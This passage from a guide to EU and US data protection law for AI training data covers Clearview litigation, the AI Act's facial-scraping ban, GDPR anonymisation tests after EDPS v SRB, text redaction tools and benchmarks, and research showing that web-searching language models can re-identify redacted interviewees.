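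The class action against Clearview shows the act's effect. The company could not afford a large immediate payment, so the parties agreed in 2023 that the class would receive the value of a 23% stake if Clearview went public or was sold. Illinois residents would each get ten shares of this money, residents of California, New York or Virginia five, and everyone else in the country one. Hamilton found that differences between state laws might well justify such a split, and called the claims from the other three states "novel and untested" compared with those from Illinois.

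The appeals court nevertheless overturned the settlement's approval on 13 July 2026, because nobody had represented the people who were to receive one share when the parties divided the money. It did not object to paying class members with a stake in the company, or to the lack of new limits on Clearview's business. According to their lawyers at Public Citizen, the objectors had argued that the deal effectively required class members to endorse the activity they were suing over. The case is back in the district court, so class members have received nothing from the deal so far.

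Clearview's earlier settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, in 2022, has had more practical effect. It permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to the database unless it complies with the Illinois act, and requires an opt-out programme for Illinois residents. Clearview's customers are now American government agencies and their contractors. But neither that settlement nor the European fines stopped the scraping. The ICO put the database at more than 20 billion images in 2022, and by October 2025 the company claimed more than 60 billion, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

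#### Suits over AI training and transcription

The Illinois act has been harder to use against companies that train models elsewhere. In 2019 IBM published measurements of about a million faces from Flickr photographs to help developers make face recognition less biased. Two Illinois residents sued Microsoft and Amazon for obtaining the dataset. In October 2022 a federal judge in Seattle ruled for both companies because the relevant conduct had not taken place primarily in Illinois.

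The measurements must also be capable of identifying someone. In 2024 a federal appeals court rejected a claim over numerical "face signatures" that Facebook had computed for people without accounts, because the company could not identify anyone from them. This requirement is close to the European definition of biometric data. But the Illinois act has no equivalent of Article 9's purpose test, so a voice cloner that computes a voiceprint may need a release even if it never uses the voiceprint to identify the speaker.

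In December 2025 an Illinois woman sued Fireflies.AI, whose software transcribes online meetings, alleging that it had made voiceprints of participants without their written consent. Labelling speakers could therefore be expensive in Illinois, even where its status under European law is uncertain.

### The AI Act's ban on scraping faces

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. The ban covers selling such a system, putting it into service for this purpose and using it. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

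According to the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines, the ban does not cover collecting faces to train a model that will not identify anyone, such as a generator of fictional people. CommonPool therefore falls outside the ban, although the dataset contains billions of pictures with faces. The ban also does not cover searching for pictures of one particular person, because such a search is targeted.

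The ban does not cover voices. Sharma and colleagues describe VoxCeleb, a research collection of more than a million clips of celebrities' speech scraped from YouTube. A company could build a voice recognition database in the same way without breaching the ban, though it would still need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR.

The ban may also not apply to Clearview. The AI Act mainly covers systems that companies offer in the EU or whose output is used there, and Clearview says it has no European customers. If it doesn't apply, European regulators would still have to rely on the GDPR, and Clearview has ignored the fines they imposed under that law.

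### Children's images

Photographs of children call for care under Article 6, although they are not special category data merely because they show a child. Excluding sites used mainly by minors, as the EDPB asks, does little to keep out pictures that adults post elsewhere. In June 2024 Human Rights Watch reported finding 170 photographs of Brazilian children in LAION-5B after examining less than 0.0001% of the dataset. Many came from family blogs and similar pages. If a picture posted by an adult reveals a child's illness, the developer can hardly claim that the child manifestly made it public.

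Developers could instead use age-estimation software to discard every picture that appears to show a child. Estimating age does not require identifying anyone, so it would not normally involve biometric data in the sense of Article 9. The software would miss some children. It would also discard pictures of some young-looking adults, which is a small loss for most image models.

Recordings of children are harder to leave out, because a speech recognition model trained without them will probably transcribe children's speech poorly. A developer that wants its product to work in schools would do better to record a few hundred children with their parents' explicit consent than to scrape family videos.

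## Testing whether a dataset is anonymous

The GDPR does not cover anonymous data, so a developer that anonymises a dataset can train on it without a legal ground, an exception under Article 9 or a notice to the people it describes. But anonymising is itself a use of personal data, so the developer needs a legal ground for that step, and an Article 9 exception if the data is sensitive. The EDPB presumes that whatever justified the earlier processing also covers the anonymisation, if both are part of the same activity and serve the same purposes.

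Data is anonymous if it does not relate to a person, or if nobody can identify that person by means reasonably likely to be used. Data can relate to people without describing them. For example, a taxi company that tracks its cars to plan routes also records when each driver takes a break. Most disputes are about identification. The risk of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it need not be zero. According to the Court of Justice, a means of identification does not count if it is impossible, if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour, or if the law prohibits it.

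The EDPB interprets legal prohibitions on re-identification narrowly. A contract that forbids re-identification doesn't qualify, because the parties can revise or ignore it. Even a real legal prohibition doesn't count if there is good evidence that people will break it. In one EDPB example, a media company shares data that can be re-identified only with information on its own servers. Hackers have broken into its systems before, so the data is not anonymous for a hacker who could obtain both the data and that information. The EDPB also warns against assuming that a recipient has no motive to identify anyone, since identification can happen by accident.

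### Pseudonymised data

Removing the names from a dataset often produces pseudonymised data. The controller replaces each name with a code and stores the key that links codes to names separately, under protection. The data is personal for that controller as long as the controller has the key.

A fixed code can also help people without the key re-identify a patient, because it gathers the patient's visits into one growing record, and a long enough series of dates and prescriptions will fit only one person. *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients* (Rijo, 2026) reports that IQVIA, a health data company, had called records from 800 family doctors anonymous. The records kept one fixed code per patient, and the regulator found that this made re-identification possible. It gave IQVIA 120 days to change how it handles the data.

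### *EDPS v SRB*

In 2017 the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, arranged the sale of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It later asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors whether they should receive compensation. They first registered with proof of their identity and holdings, then commented through an online form that gave each comment a random 33-digit code. According to the Court of Justice (CJEU) judgment *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025), 2,855 people submitted 23,822 comments. The SRB passed 1,104 of these to the consultancy Deloitte, which had assessed whether the investors would have done better in ordinary insolvency proceedings. Deloitte received the codes, but only the SRB could link them to names.

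Five complaints followed because the SRB's privacy statement had not mentioned Deloitte. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) sided with the complainants. The SRB objected that the comments were not personal data for Deloitte, and in 2023 the EU's General Court annulled the EDPS's decision. The Court of Justice set that judgment aside on 4 September 2025.

The Court held that an opinion necessarily relates to the person who expresses it. It also held that pseudonymisation can prevent people other than the controller from identifying anyone, so it disagreed with the EDPS, which had treated pseudonymised data as personal for everyone as long as a key exists somewhere. The comments were therefore personal data for the SRB, but not necessarily for Deloitte.

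Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach*, derives four conditions for a recipient to treat pseudonymised data as non-personal. The controller's safeguards must prevent anyone from attributing the data to a person, and the recipient must be unable to undo those safeguards. The recipient must also have no other way to identify the people, and must not pass the data to anyone who can identify them. A comment such as "I inherited my shares from my father, who ran the branch in our village" could fail the third condition because its content could identify the writer, even if a code replaced the writer's name.

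The SRB nevertheless lost on the duty to inform. *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court's press release, explains that this duty is part of the relationship between the controller and the data subject. The Court therefore considered what the SRB knew when it collected the comments, which included who had written them. This makes sense, because people need to know who will read their comments before they submit them. A hospital that plans to share coded scans with a model developer must likewise tell its patients, even if the developer could never identify them.

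### Whose perspective counts

The EDPB's draft Guidelines 02/2026 build on this judgment. Under them, a controller first asks for whom the data is meant to be anonymous. If it publishes the data, that means everyone. If it keeps the data in a secure system, that means the people who might realistically get access, who can include authorised staff, a dishonest employee or a hacker.

Because processors have to adopt the controller's perspective, a retailer can't make customer records anonymous for its analytics agency by withholding the names. An independent research institute that receives records from a hospital doesn't have to adopt the hospital's perspective, because it decides for itself what to do with them. On its blog Inside Privacy (2026), the law firm Covington finds the processor rule striking because the SRB had itself shared its data with a processor, which the Court could not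 take into account.

Under the draft, a controller can run the assessment in two ways. In the contextual approach, the controller examines each relevant entity's ability to identify people. This follows the legal test, but the controller may overlook an entity's capabilities and wrongly call the data anonymous. In the simplified approach, the controller ignores the differences between entities and asks whether anyone could identify a person. It may then treat data as personal when it is not legally personal. A controller can start with the simplified approach and turn to the contextual one if it finds a problem. For a dataset on the open web, the two should usually give the same result.

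### The three criteria

Under either approach, the controller tests the data against three criteria. If the data meets all of them, the controller may treat it as anonymous.

No Record Isolation requires that no combination of values in the data belongs to only one person. Van Bael & Bellis' *Anonymisation Key Takeaways from the EDPBs Draft Guidelines* (2026) gives the example of a staff dataset that has no names but includes only one part-time director in the legal department within a given salary band.

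No Linkage requires that nobody can match a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record about the same person in another dataset. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026) describes the EDPB's example of a board game shop that removes customers' names from its purchase records. Some of these customers list the same combinations of games on a public website.

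No Inference requires that nobody can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion from the data. A conclusion is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests, relies on the dataset, and could not have come from general knowledge or from data about the general population. Totals can fail this test. In one example, a company reports that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal report shows that it has six engineers and that the five in one team earn €480,000, so the sixth earns €70,000.

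#### Testing with and without a record

A controller can find out whether a conclusion relies on someone's data by anonymising the dataset with and without that data and comparing the results. Let *D* be the original dataset, *D′* the same dataset without anything about that person, and *A* the anonymisation process. If an observer can conclude the same thing about the person from *A(D′)* as from *A(D)*, the conclusion doesn't rely on the person's own data. Differential privacy sets a mathematical bound on how much the two results can differ.

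Suppose a survey of 10,000 people produces the statement "Green is a popular colour", and a reader guesses from it that Connor, who took part, likes green. The survey would have produced the same statement without Connor's answer, and the reader would have made the same guess. The statement is therefore anonymous, even though "Connor likes green" is personal data.

This distinction matters for machine learning because models are built to apply patterns to new people. In another of the EDPB's examples, a bank learns from old loan records that people with certain attributes often fail to repay, so it infers that a new applicant with those attributes is a high risk. The prediction is personal data about the applicant, but it does not make the old records personal data. The result would be different if someone could prompt a model to reveal a particular borrower's debts.

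A controller that has deleted the original dataset cannot repeat the anonymisation, but it can instead show that the conclusion could have come from general knowledge.

### A worked example

Suppose a clinic in Lyon wants to give a developer photographs for training a model that recognises skin diseases. It has replaced the patients' names with numbers, and one patient, a baker, is now patient 6.

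| Patient | Age | Postcode | Photograph | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 69001 | Face | Eczema |
| 2 | 33 | 69003 | Face | Psoriasis |
| 3 | 36 | 69006 | Face | Eczema |
| 4 | 38 | 69003 | Face | Psoriasis |
| 5 | 42 | 69002 | Face | Lupus |
| 6 | 47 | 69007 | Face | Lupus |
| 7 | 49 | 69008 | Face | Lupus |

The table fails No Record Isolation because every patient has a different age. The clinic therefore replaces the ages with ten-year bands and shortens the postcodes to 690. Leaving the photographs aside, the table now shows two patients in their thirties with eczema, two in their thirties with psoriasis, and three in their forties with lupus, so no combination of attributes is unique. *Explaining k-anonymity* (Rijo, 2026) defines a dataset as k-anonymous if every record has the same indirectly identifying attributes as at least k − 1 others. The table is 3-anonymous because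 each patient shares an age band and postcode with at least two others.

The photographs make every record unique again. The EDPB counts an image as one of the values in a record, and no two of these patients have the same face. Even a picture of 200 by 200 pixels has 120,000 colour values. The clinic can't round these into broad bands, as it did with the ages, and still show the disease clearly. Adding more pictures of the baker wouldn't help either, because all pictures known to show him belong to one record.

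The photographs also make the dataset fail the linkage test. Age and postcode are fairly weak clues by themselves, because a district of 80,000 people has roughly a thousand residents aged 47. But face recognition software could match the clinic's picture of the baker with the portrait on the photographer's website, where the caption gives his name. A stranger would then learn that he has lupus. If the clinic removes the photographs and keeps the age bands, three records fit the baker equally well, and nobody can tell which is his.

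However, a neighbour who knows that the baker took part and is 47 can infer that he has lupus without knowing which record is his, because all three patients in their forties have it. To test this inference, the clinic removes the baker's record and repeats the anonymisation. If its procedure leaves out any group of fewer than three patients, it now omits the two remaining patients in their forties, and the neighbour learns nothing about the baker. The inference therefore relied on the baker's data, so the table fails the test.

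The clinic can fix this by merging the two age bands. The neighbour then sees three cases of lupus among seven patients and puts the baker's chance of having it at 43%. Without the baker's record, it would be two in six, or 33%. The EDPB sets no numerical threshold, but this difference is probably too small to make the neighbour treat the baker differently.

| Version of the table | No Record Isolation | No Linkage | No Inference |
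|---|---|---|---|
| Exact ages and postcodes, with photographs | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Ten-year bands and short postcodes, with photographs | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Ten-year bands and short postcodes, no photographs | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| One age band and short postcodes, no photographs | Passes | Passes | Probably passes |

The last version is useless to the developer, who needs the photographs.

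### When the data fails a criterion

Data that fails a criterion may still be anonymous. If a record is unique, the controller asks whether anyone could use that uniqueness to single out a person. PPC Land describes the EDPB's example of a cinema survey with thirty free-text questions. Almost every set of answers is unique, but nothing in them points to an identifiable person, so the survey can be anonymous. A close-up of a patch of skin might be anonymous for the same reason, if it shows no tattoo or distinctive birthmark.

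If a record can be linked to another dataset, the controller tests the combined data against the three criteria again. If the data fails the inference test, it is harder to show that it is anonymous, because the conclusion already concerns an identifiable person. The controller can still use the contextual approach to show that none of the relevant entities could draw that conclusion.

The EDPB does this for a research institute with a table of diagnoses by sex, year of birth and shortened postcode. A patient's relatives could work out the diagnosis if they had the table and knew the patient was in it. But the institute restricts access, prevents copying and keeps no record of who took part. It assumes the table might leak and still finds it extremely unlikely that a relative would receive it. The clinic's third version, with ten-year bands and no photographs, could be anonymous for such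 an institute, but the versions with photographs could not, because a stranger can search for a face without knowing who took part.

One identifiable person makes a whole dataset personal data, unless the controller separates that person's records from the rest. A developer could anonymise the records of 999,999 out of a million patients in a training set and still have to apply the GDPR to the entire set.

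### Changes from the 2014 opinion

The draft is meant to replace Opinion 05/2014 of the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor. According to McCann FitzGerald's *New EDPB Guidelines on Anonymisation*, that opinion already contained all three criteria, although it called No Record Isolation "No Singling Out". The draft changes how controllers apply the criteria.

| Matter | 2014 opinion | 2026 draft |
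|---|---|---|
| Controller keeps the original records | A copy without names that it hands over is still personal data | The copy may be anonymous for the recipient |
| A unique record | Treated as singling out | Calls for a further check on whether anyone could single out the person |
| Inference | Deducing an attribute with significant probability | Only specific and meaningful inferences count |
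| Techniques | Compares methods such as adding noise and k-anonymity | Recommends no particular method |

The change to the inference criterion is the most useful for AI developers. Read literally, the 2014 wording could cover almost any statistic that might help someone guess something about a person, including how popular the colour green is. But the 2014 opinion gave engineers more practical help, because it explained the strengths of each technique and the common mistakes in using it.

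### When a finding of anonymity lapses

The EDPB expects re-identification to become easier as techniques improve and more information about people becomes available. It notes that most known techniques already run on ordinary computers, and that AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, will probably reduce the time and cost further. An agent could search public sources for details that match a record and combine what it finds, which might have taken an investigator days. Language models can already identify some writers from their text alone.

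If the risk of identification is no longer insignificant, the data becomes personal again and whoever controls it must comply with the GDPR. The EDPB therefore recommends periodic reassessment and a safety margin in contextual assessments. A leak elsewhere can also make a dataset personal again if it releases the information needed to identify the people in it.

Controllers that found their data anonymous under the 2014 opinion don't have to repeat the assessment just because the guidelines have changed, but their data can still become personal if identification becomes easier. A company that published a dataset in 2018 can withdraw its own copy, but other copies may remain on thousands of computers. *Anonymisation After SRB*, a commentary on the draft, objects that the EDPB doesn't specify how often controllers must reassess their data, or who is responsible after they have shared it.

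### An incentive or a gap?

Supporters of the relative test argue that it gives controllers a reason to anonymise. If data remained personal for everyone as long as a key existed anywhere, a hospital would gain little legally by removing details before sharing its records. *Context Is Not a Loophole* warns that controllers would then keep processing personal data under heavier and more opaque arrangements. *Anonymisation After SRB* adds that the processor rule stops companies from escaping the GDPR by outsourcing.

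The EDPS (2025) argued in its pleading in the SRB case that protection must begin as soon as the risk of identification is not insignificant, and that identification was a reasonable possibility because the SRB still had the key. If data is anonymous for a recipient, people lose their GDPR rights against that recipient. A patient, for example, couldn't use the GDPR to make a research institute delete her record, and the institute would have no GDPR duty to keep it secure. She could still be harmed if the record later reached someone who recognised her.

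The EDPB's draft closes part of this gap. If a recipient is reasonably likely to pass the data to someone who may be able to identify the people in it, the data is personal for the recipient too. The Commission's Digital Omnibus would have weakened this safeguard. According to PPC Land, the EDPB and the EDPS objected that one clause contradicted the SRB judgment. Under that clause, data would not become personal for one holder merely because the next holder could identify someone.

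The relative test is the better rule, because it rewards a controller for reducing a real risk. However, it is hard to enforce. A recipient that considers its data anonymous has no duty under the GDPR to document why, so a regulator may never learn that the dataset exists. *Anonymisation After SRB* proposes that when controllers use recognised methods, test them and submit to independent audits, their data should be presumed anonymous unless someone shows otherwise. Auditing the recipients as well would address much of the critics' concern.

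## Removing identifying details from text

The clinic in Lyon could round its patients' ages because they stood in a column. Emails and forum posts have no columns, so a developer has to find the identifying details before it can remove them. Suppose an online shop wants to train a model on its customers' emails, and an invented customer has written this one:

> This is Odile Marchetti, 06 39 98 12 34. The hive scale you sold me stopped working in May. I keep bees on the roof of the Annecy courthouse, where I was a judge until 2019, and since my hip operation I can't lift the hives to weigh them. Please call after six and ask for Odile.

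Direct identifiers, such as a full name or telephone number, point to a person by themselves. Pilán, Lison and colleagues (2022), in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, define quasi-identifiers as publicly known facts that identify nobody alone but may do so together. Gender, birth date and postal code, for example, together single out between 63% and 87% of Americans. Less common details can have the same effect. Probably only one former Annecy judge keeps bees on the courthouse roof, so if a text includes those details and also discusses her hip, a reader could work out who she is and learn about her hip even if her name were removed.

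### The methods

#### Pattern matching

The cheapest method is to search for details with a fixed format, as the curators of web datasets do for email addresses. Some patterns include a check on the digits. The last digit of a payment card number follows from the others by a formula, so a tool can rule out about nine in ten random numbers of the same length. In Odile's email, a pattern finds only the telephone number:

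> This is Odile Marchetti, XXX. The hive scale you sold me stopped working in May. I keep bees on the roof of the Annecy courthouse, where I was a judge until 2019, and since my hip operation I can't lift the hives to weigh them. Please call after six and ask for Odile.

#### Named-entity recognition

Developers find names with named-entity recognition (NER). They train a model on labelled sentences to mark people, places, organisations and dates using the surrounding words.

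Presidio combines both methods. According to Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer* documentation, the tool runs a set of recognisers over the text, each of which looks for one or more kinds of detail using patterns, NER or other rules. Nearby words can help, since ten digits after "call me on" are more likely to be a telephone number. A company can add its own recognisers, such as one for its customer numbers. Microsoft warns on the *Presidio* home page that there is "no guarantee that Presidio will find all sensitive information". Newer detectors rely more on context. OpenAI built its Privacy Filter by converting a small language model to label the words of a text instead of generating new ones.

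A good NER tool would leave this:

> This is XXX, XXX. The hive scale you sold me stopped working in XXX. I keep bees on the roof of the XXX courthouse, where I was a judge until XXX, and since my hip operation I can't lift the hives to weigh them. Please call after six and ask for XXX.

#### Placeholders and substitutes

A row of crosses hides whether the person at the end is the one at the beginning. Numbered placeholders keep that information:

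> This is PERSON-1, PHONE-1. The hive scale you sold me stopped working in DATE-1. I keep bees on the roof of the PLACE-1 courthouse, where I was a judge until DATE-2, and since my hip operation I can't lift the hives to weigh them. Please call after six and ask for PERSON-1.

A model trained on such emails may learn to write "PERSON-1" to customers. Sinha, Saha and Saha (2025), in *Current State in Privacy-Preserving Text Preprocessing for Domain-Agnostic NLP*, describe the alternative, which is to insert realistic substitutes, for example from the public database Wikidata:

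> This is Hélène Garnier, 06 39 98 56 78. The hive scale you sold me stopped working in June. I keep bees on the roof of the Chambéry courthouse, where I was a judge until 2016, and since my hip operation I can't lift the hives to weigh them. Please call after six and ask for Hélène.

Substitutes also make it harder to spot a real name that the tool missed, because it looks like the invented ones. But they can create false statements about real people. For example, readers could take this email to be about a judge who did leave the Chambéry court in 2016.

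#### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can also obscure the quasi-identifiers. The simplest approach is to instruct it once to rewrite the text without identifying details. Robin Staab and others published a method in 2025 that infers personal attributes from the text, rewrites whatever revealed them, and repeats both steps until nothing more can be inferred or a limit is reached.

Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, add a web search at the start to find out which details could identify this particular writer. Their system, AURA, masks those passages and drafts several replacements. It then picks the version that reveals least, and uses the loss of useful content only to break ties. Odile's email might become:

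> The hive scale I bought from you has stopped working. I keep bees on a roof in town, and for health reasons I can't lift the hives to weigh them. Please call me in the evening.

#### Rewriting with a formal guarantee

None of these methods comes with a proof. Differential privacy can provide one if a program replaces every word at random and limits how strongly the replacement depends on the original. For any two original words *w* and *w′* and any replacement *v*, the program must satisfy

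Pr(*v* given *w*) ≤ e^ε × Pr(*v* given *w′*).

When ε is close to zero, "judge" and "plumber" are almost equally likely to produce any given replacement, so a reader learns next to nothing from it. When ε is 10, one can be 22,000 times as likely as the other. The values also add up across a text, so fifty words at 10 each give a total of 500. At a strict setting, the email might read:

Removing names, addresses and identification numbers from text does not necessarily make it anonymous. Under the GDPR, text remains personal data if someone can be identified from it by means reasonably likely to be used, including by combining it with other information. Automated tools can find many direct identifiers, but they may miss unusual spellings or indirect clues, such as a rare job mentioned alongside a small town. Language models can also infer details that the text never states. "Beyond Memorization: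 Violating Privacy Via Inference with Large Language Models" reports that models could infer attributes such as location and income from Reddit posts, and that some of these inferences remained possible after the text was processed with an anonymization tool. Removing more detail lowers the risk of identification but can also make the text less useful for training. Developers should therefore test whether people can still be identified from the edited text and, if they can, continue to treat it as personal data.

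### Scoring redaction

Pilán and colleagues' benchmark contains 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. Annotators marked what a redactor should mask to protect the person who brought the case. A detail counts as found only if the tool masks every mention of it, so masking "Odile Marchetti" but leaving "ask for Odile" counts as a miss.

Presidio's recall on the test set was 71% by the usual measure, but it fully masked only 46% of direct identifiers. It missed the court's case numbers, which anyone can look up and which it had not been trained to detect. A general NER model masked 94% of direct identifiers, largely because case numbers happened to fit its category for numbers, but more than half of what it masked did not need masking. Pilán and colleagues also trained a model on the annotated judgments, and it masked all the direct identifiers and 92% of the quasi-identifiers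 in the test set. Training on similar documents evidently helps, but a web-scale dataset has no single type of document to train on.

Another weakness of recall is that it gives every detail equal weight. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) point out in *RAT-Bench* that a tool can score well by removing gender and large states while leaving dates of birth. Their benchmark therefore measures whether somebody could still identify the person. They drew profiles from American census data and had GPT-4.1 write medical conversations, chatbot sessions and meetings around them, each with one direct identifier and five indirect ones. After a tool had redacted the text, they used GPT-4.1 to try to infer the details.

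An attack succeeds if it recovers a direct identifier, or enough facts to give more than a one in five chance of picking the right person from the US population. Texts that only implied the indirect identifiers contained no direct identifiers.

| Tool | Successful attacks, details in standard form | Details in unusual form | Details only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
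| Microsoft's Azure service | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's redaction prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Iterative rewriting, given the exact list of details | 2% | 18% | 18% |
| Iterative rewriting, given Presidio's general list | 56% | 84% | 26% |

Azure did well partly because it removed a lot of harmless text. The last two rows differ only in what the researchers told the method to look for, which is discouraging for a developer that doesn't know what its documents contain.

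A present-day attacker would probably exceed all these figures, because GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025 and had no web search in this test. Krčo and colleagues also tried newer models, but GPT-5, for instance, often refused to guess.

### Recall and missed identifiers

Suppose a tool has 95% recall, meaning it finds each identifier with a probability of 95%, and its misses are independent. If a document contains ten identifiers, the chance of finding them all is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of such documents keep at least one. With 99% recall, that share is still almost 10%. Reducing it to 1% requires 99.9% recall.

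Real misses are not independent, because a tool that does not recognise a certain telephone format will miss it every time. This may concentrate the failures in fewer documents. In the extreme case, only 5% of documents would be affected, but each would keep all ten identifiers. The simple formula can also be too optimistic. In Krčo and colleagues' results, a noise-based method called TEM failed on 33% of texts with one direct identifier. From that rate, the formula predicts failure on 86% of texts with five, but the measured figure was 94%.

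Recent detectors have recall far below 95% on difficult tests. *GLiNER2-PII* (2026) reports that its model found 72% of the identifiers in legal documents and 68% in medical ones. OpenAI's Privacy Filter found 64% to 67% in the same documents, and about three quarters of what it flagged was wrong. At 72% recall, 96% of documents with ten identifiers would keep at least one.

*An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (2025) compares ways of detecting personal details in text from 13 locales. Pattern matching combined with a language model found 61% of the details, against 44% for language models alone and 36% for named-entity recognition (NER). The comparison favours the combined method because its developers built it for the types of detail in the test.

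*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors in 25 languages on 51 types of personal detail. For the most sensitive types, such as religion, health and criminal offences, Presidio's recall was 7%, the Privacy Filter's 57%, GPT-4.1's 74% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's 77%. Presidio found 2% of partial details, such as "J. Smith", while the two large language models found 78% and 84%. The test puts Presidio at a disadvantage because its standard categories do not include many of the 51 types. The results may also overstate how well the language models work on real text, because the test texts are synthetic and state things like a person's religion more plainly than people usually do.

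When a large language model does the redacting, the results depend less on the language of the text. In Krčo and colleagues' benchmark, attacks on text redacted with Presidio succeeded in 48% of cases in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese. With GPT-4.1 as the redactor, the rate was between 24% and 26% in all three languages.

### Identifying authors from redacted text

In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing some identifying details. A month later, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) reported that commercially available models with web search had linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific publications. Li needed only a few instructions in plain English.

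Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, identified nine of 33 scientists from the same collection and judged two further matches wrong. Nobody has confirmed the nine with the interviewees. For a firmer test, the researchers took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles. They removed names, links and handles, then gave a summary of each person's posts to a model that could search the web. It named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 incorrectly, so 90% of its answers were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

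They also searched about 89,000 forum users for the accounts that matched 987 LinkedIn profiles. With a threshold that kept 99% of the answers correct, they found 45.1% of those accounts. An older statistical method found 0.1%.

Another experiment shows that people become easier to identify as they reveal more ordinary facts. The researchers split Reddit users' comments about films into two sets and tried to match each user across the sets, requiring at least 90% of the matches to be correct. They matched 3% of users who had mentioned one film in both sets, and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

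People who link their forum account to their CV are making little effort to stay anonymous, so the 67% probably overstates the risk for a careful user. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that wrong answers should be no more common among careful users. This claim is difficult to check without exposing people who want to remain anonymous.

Wen and Li (2026) avoided that problem in *AgentDoxx* by using 822 synthetic interviews based on real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit. The best models identified 47% to 48% of the people. Even without web search, three of the models identified 15% to 28% from what they had learned in training. In six of the search-enabled setups, high-confidence answers were right 89% to 97% of the time, so an attacker can also tell which answers to trust.

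Wen and Li then tested defences on 143 transcripts in which at least one model had identified the person. After Presidio had masked names and places, at least one model still succeeded on 85.3% of them. Replacing true details with plausible false ones worked better, cutting the average success rate from 75% to 34%. However, some models treated the contradictions as transcription errors and still named the right person. A failed attack may also wrongly identify someone unconnected to the transcript.

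Wen and Li chose people with a public presence online, so the 85.3% doesn't apply to text in general. When they ran an attack on all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews, they could verify 43 matches, or 3.4%. The redaction therefore protected most interviewees from this attack, although without the true identities nobody knows how many matches the researchers missed.

### The cost in usefulness

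Li, Wen and Li compared the methods on 53 of the real interviews, all of which a model had identified before further redaction. To measure usefulness, they paired facts about each interviewee's background with points the person had made, and checked how many of the 4,758 pairs a reader could still recover. The range in the middle column covers three attacking models and, for AURA, three versions of the system.

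| Method | Interviewees identified, out of 53 | Pairs still recoverable |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite, short instruction | 11–18 | 87.0% |
| One rewrite, detailed instruction | 23–33 | 96.5% |
| Iterative rewriting | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA, with web search for risky details | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 10 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Differentially private rewriting, ε = 140 | 4–10 | 59.3% |

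The detailed instruction, which also listed what to preserve, protected people less than the short one. The formal guarantee was of little use in this test. At ε = 10, the text kept no useful content. At ε = 140, the guarantee allows one original word to be about 10⁶⁰ times as likely as another, which is no practical protection. Even then, the text was less useful than AURA's. Li and colleagues both designed and tested AURA, and they used few interviews, so another group should repeat the comparison.

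These losses matter most to a researcher who studies the interviewees. The online shop needs to know that a hive scale broke and how the customer described it, not the details of her career. But heavy rewriting would replace her wording with a language model's, and the shop may be using real emails because it wants customers' own wording.

### Memorisation of what remains

Partial redaction can also shift the risk to other people. Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, inserted real email addresses once each into Wikipedia text and fine-tuned GPT-2-XL on it. They gave the model 25,000 prompts and recorded which addresses it produced. Then they removed those addresses from the data, trained again from the same starting point and repeated the prompts. The new model produced addresses that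 the old one had not. After four rounds, the same prompts produced no more addresses.

Chance differences between training runs don't explain this, because when the researchers retrained the model five times without removing anything, those models revealed fewer new addresses. Removing a random tenth of the addresses had a similar effect. The newly exposed addresses had apparently been close to memorised from the start. *The Privacy Onion Effect* (2022) had already described this pattern. Removing the most exposed training examples should have improved privacy fifteenfold, but only doubled it.

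In another of Borkar and colleagues' experiments, a model trained on all the email addresses produced 283 of them, while one trained on half produced 57. Redaction therefore lowered the total, but it can still expose a person whom an earlier test had found safe. The experiments covered only email addresses and fairly small models, so the size of the effect in a large commercial model is unknown.

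### What a developer can claim

After pattern matching, the shop can only claim that it searched for certain formats. Odile's name is still in the email, so the email is personal data for everyone who reads it.

Replacing names with placeholders or substitutes pseudonymises text at best, though developers often describe the result as anonymised. Odile's email may not even be pseudonymised, because even if the shop secures the table that links PERSON-1 to her, a reader could still identify her from a newspaper article about the judge with the beehives. An email that says only that a scale broke in May could be anonymous for a recipient without the table, but not for the shop while it keeps the originals.

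Rewriting text with a language model can support a claim that the text is anonymous for particular recipients, if the developer has tried to re-identify people in the rewritten text using current models and web search. Krčo and colleagues note that British guidance already requires controllers to consider language models when they test what a motivated intruder could find out. The test has to be large, because even if no attempt succeeds on 53 texts, the true success rate could still be about 5%, and a single identifiable person can make the whole dataset personal data. Developers should therefore remove or rewrite any identifiable text they find and test again, and they should repeat the test when better models appear.

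A developer who uses differentially private rewriting can state its ε and prove the bound, but the legal test is whether somebody could identify the person. A large ε doesn't establish whether anyone could, and a small ε leaves text that is barely useful for training.

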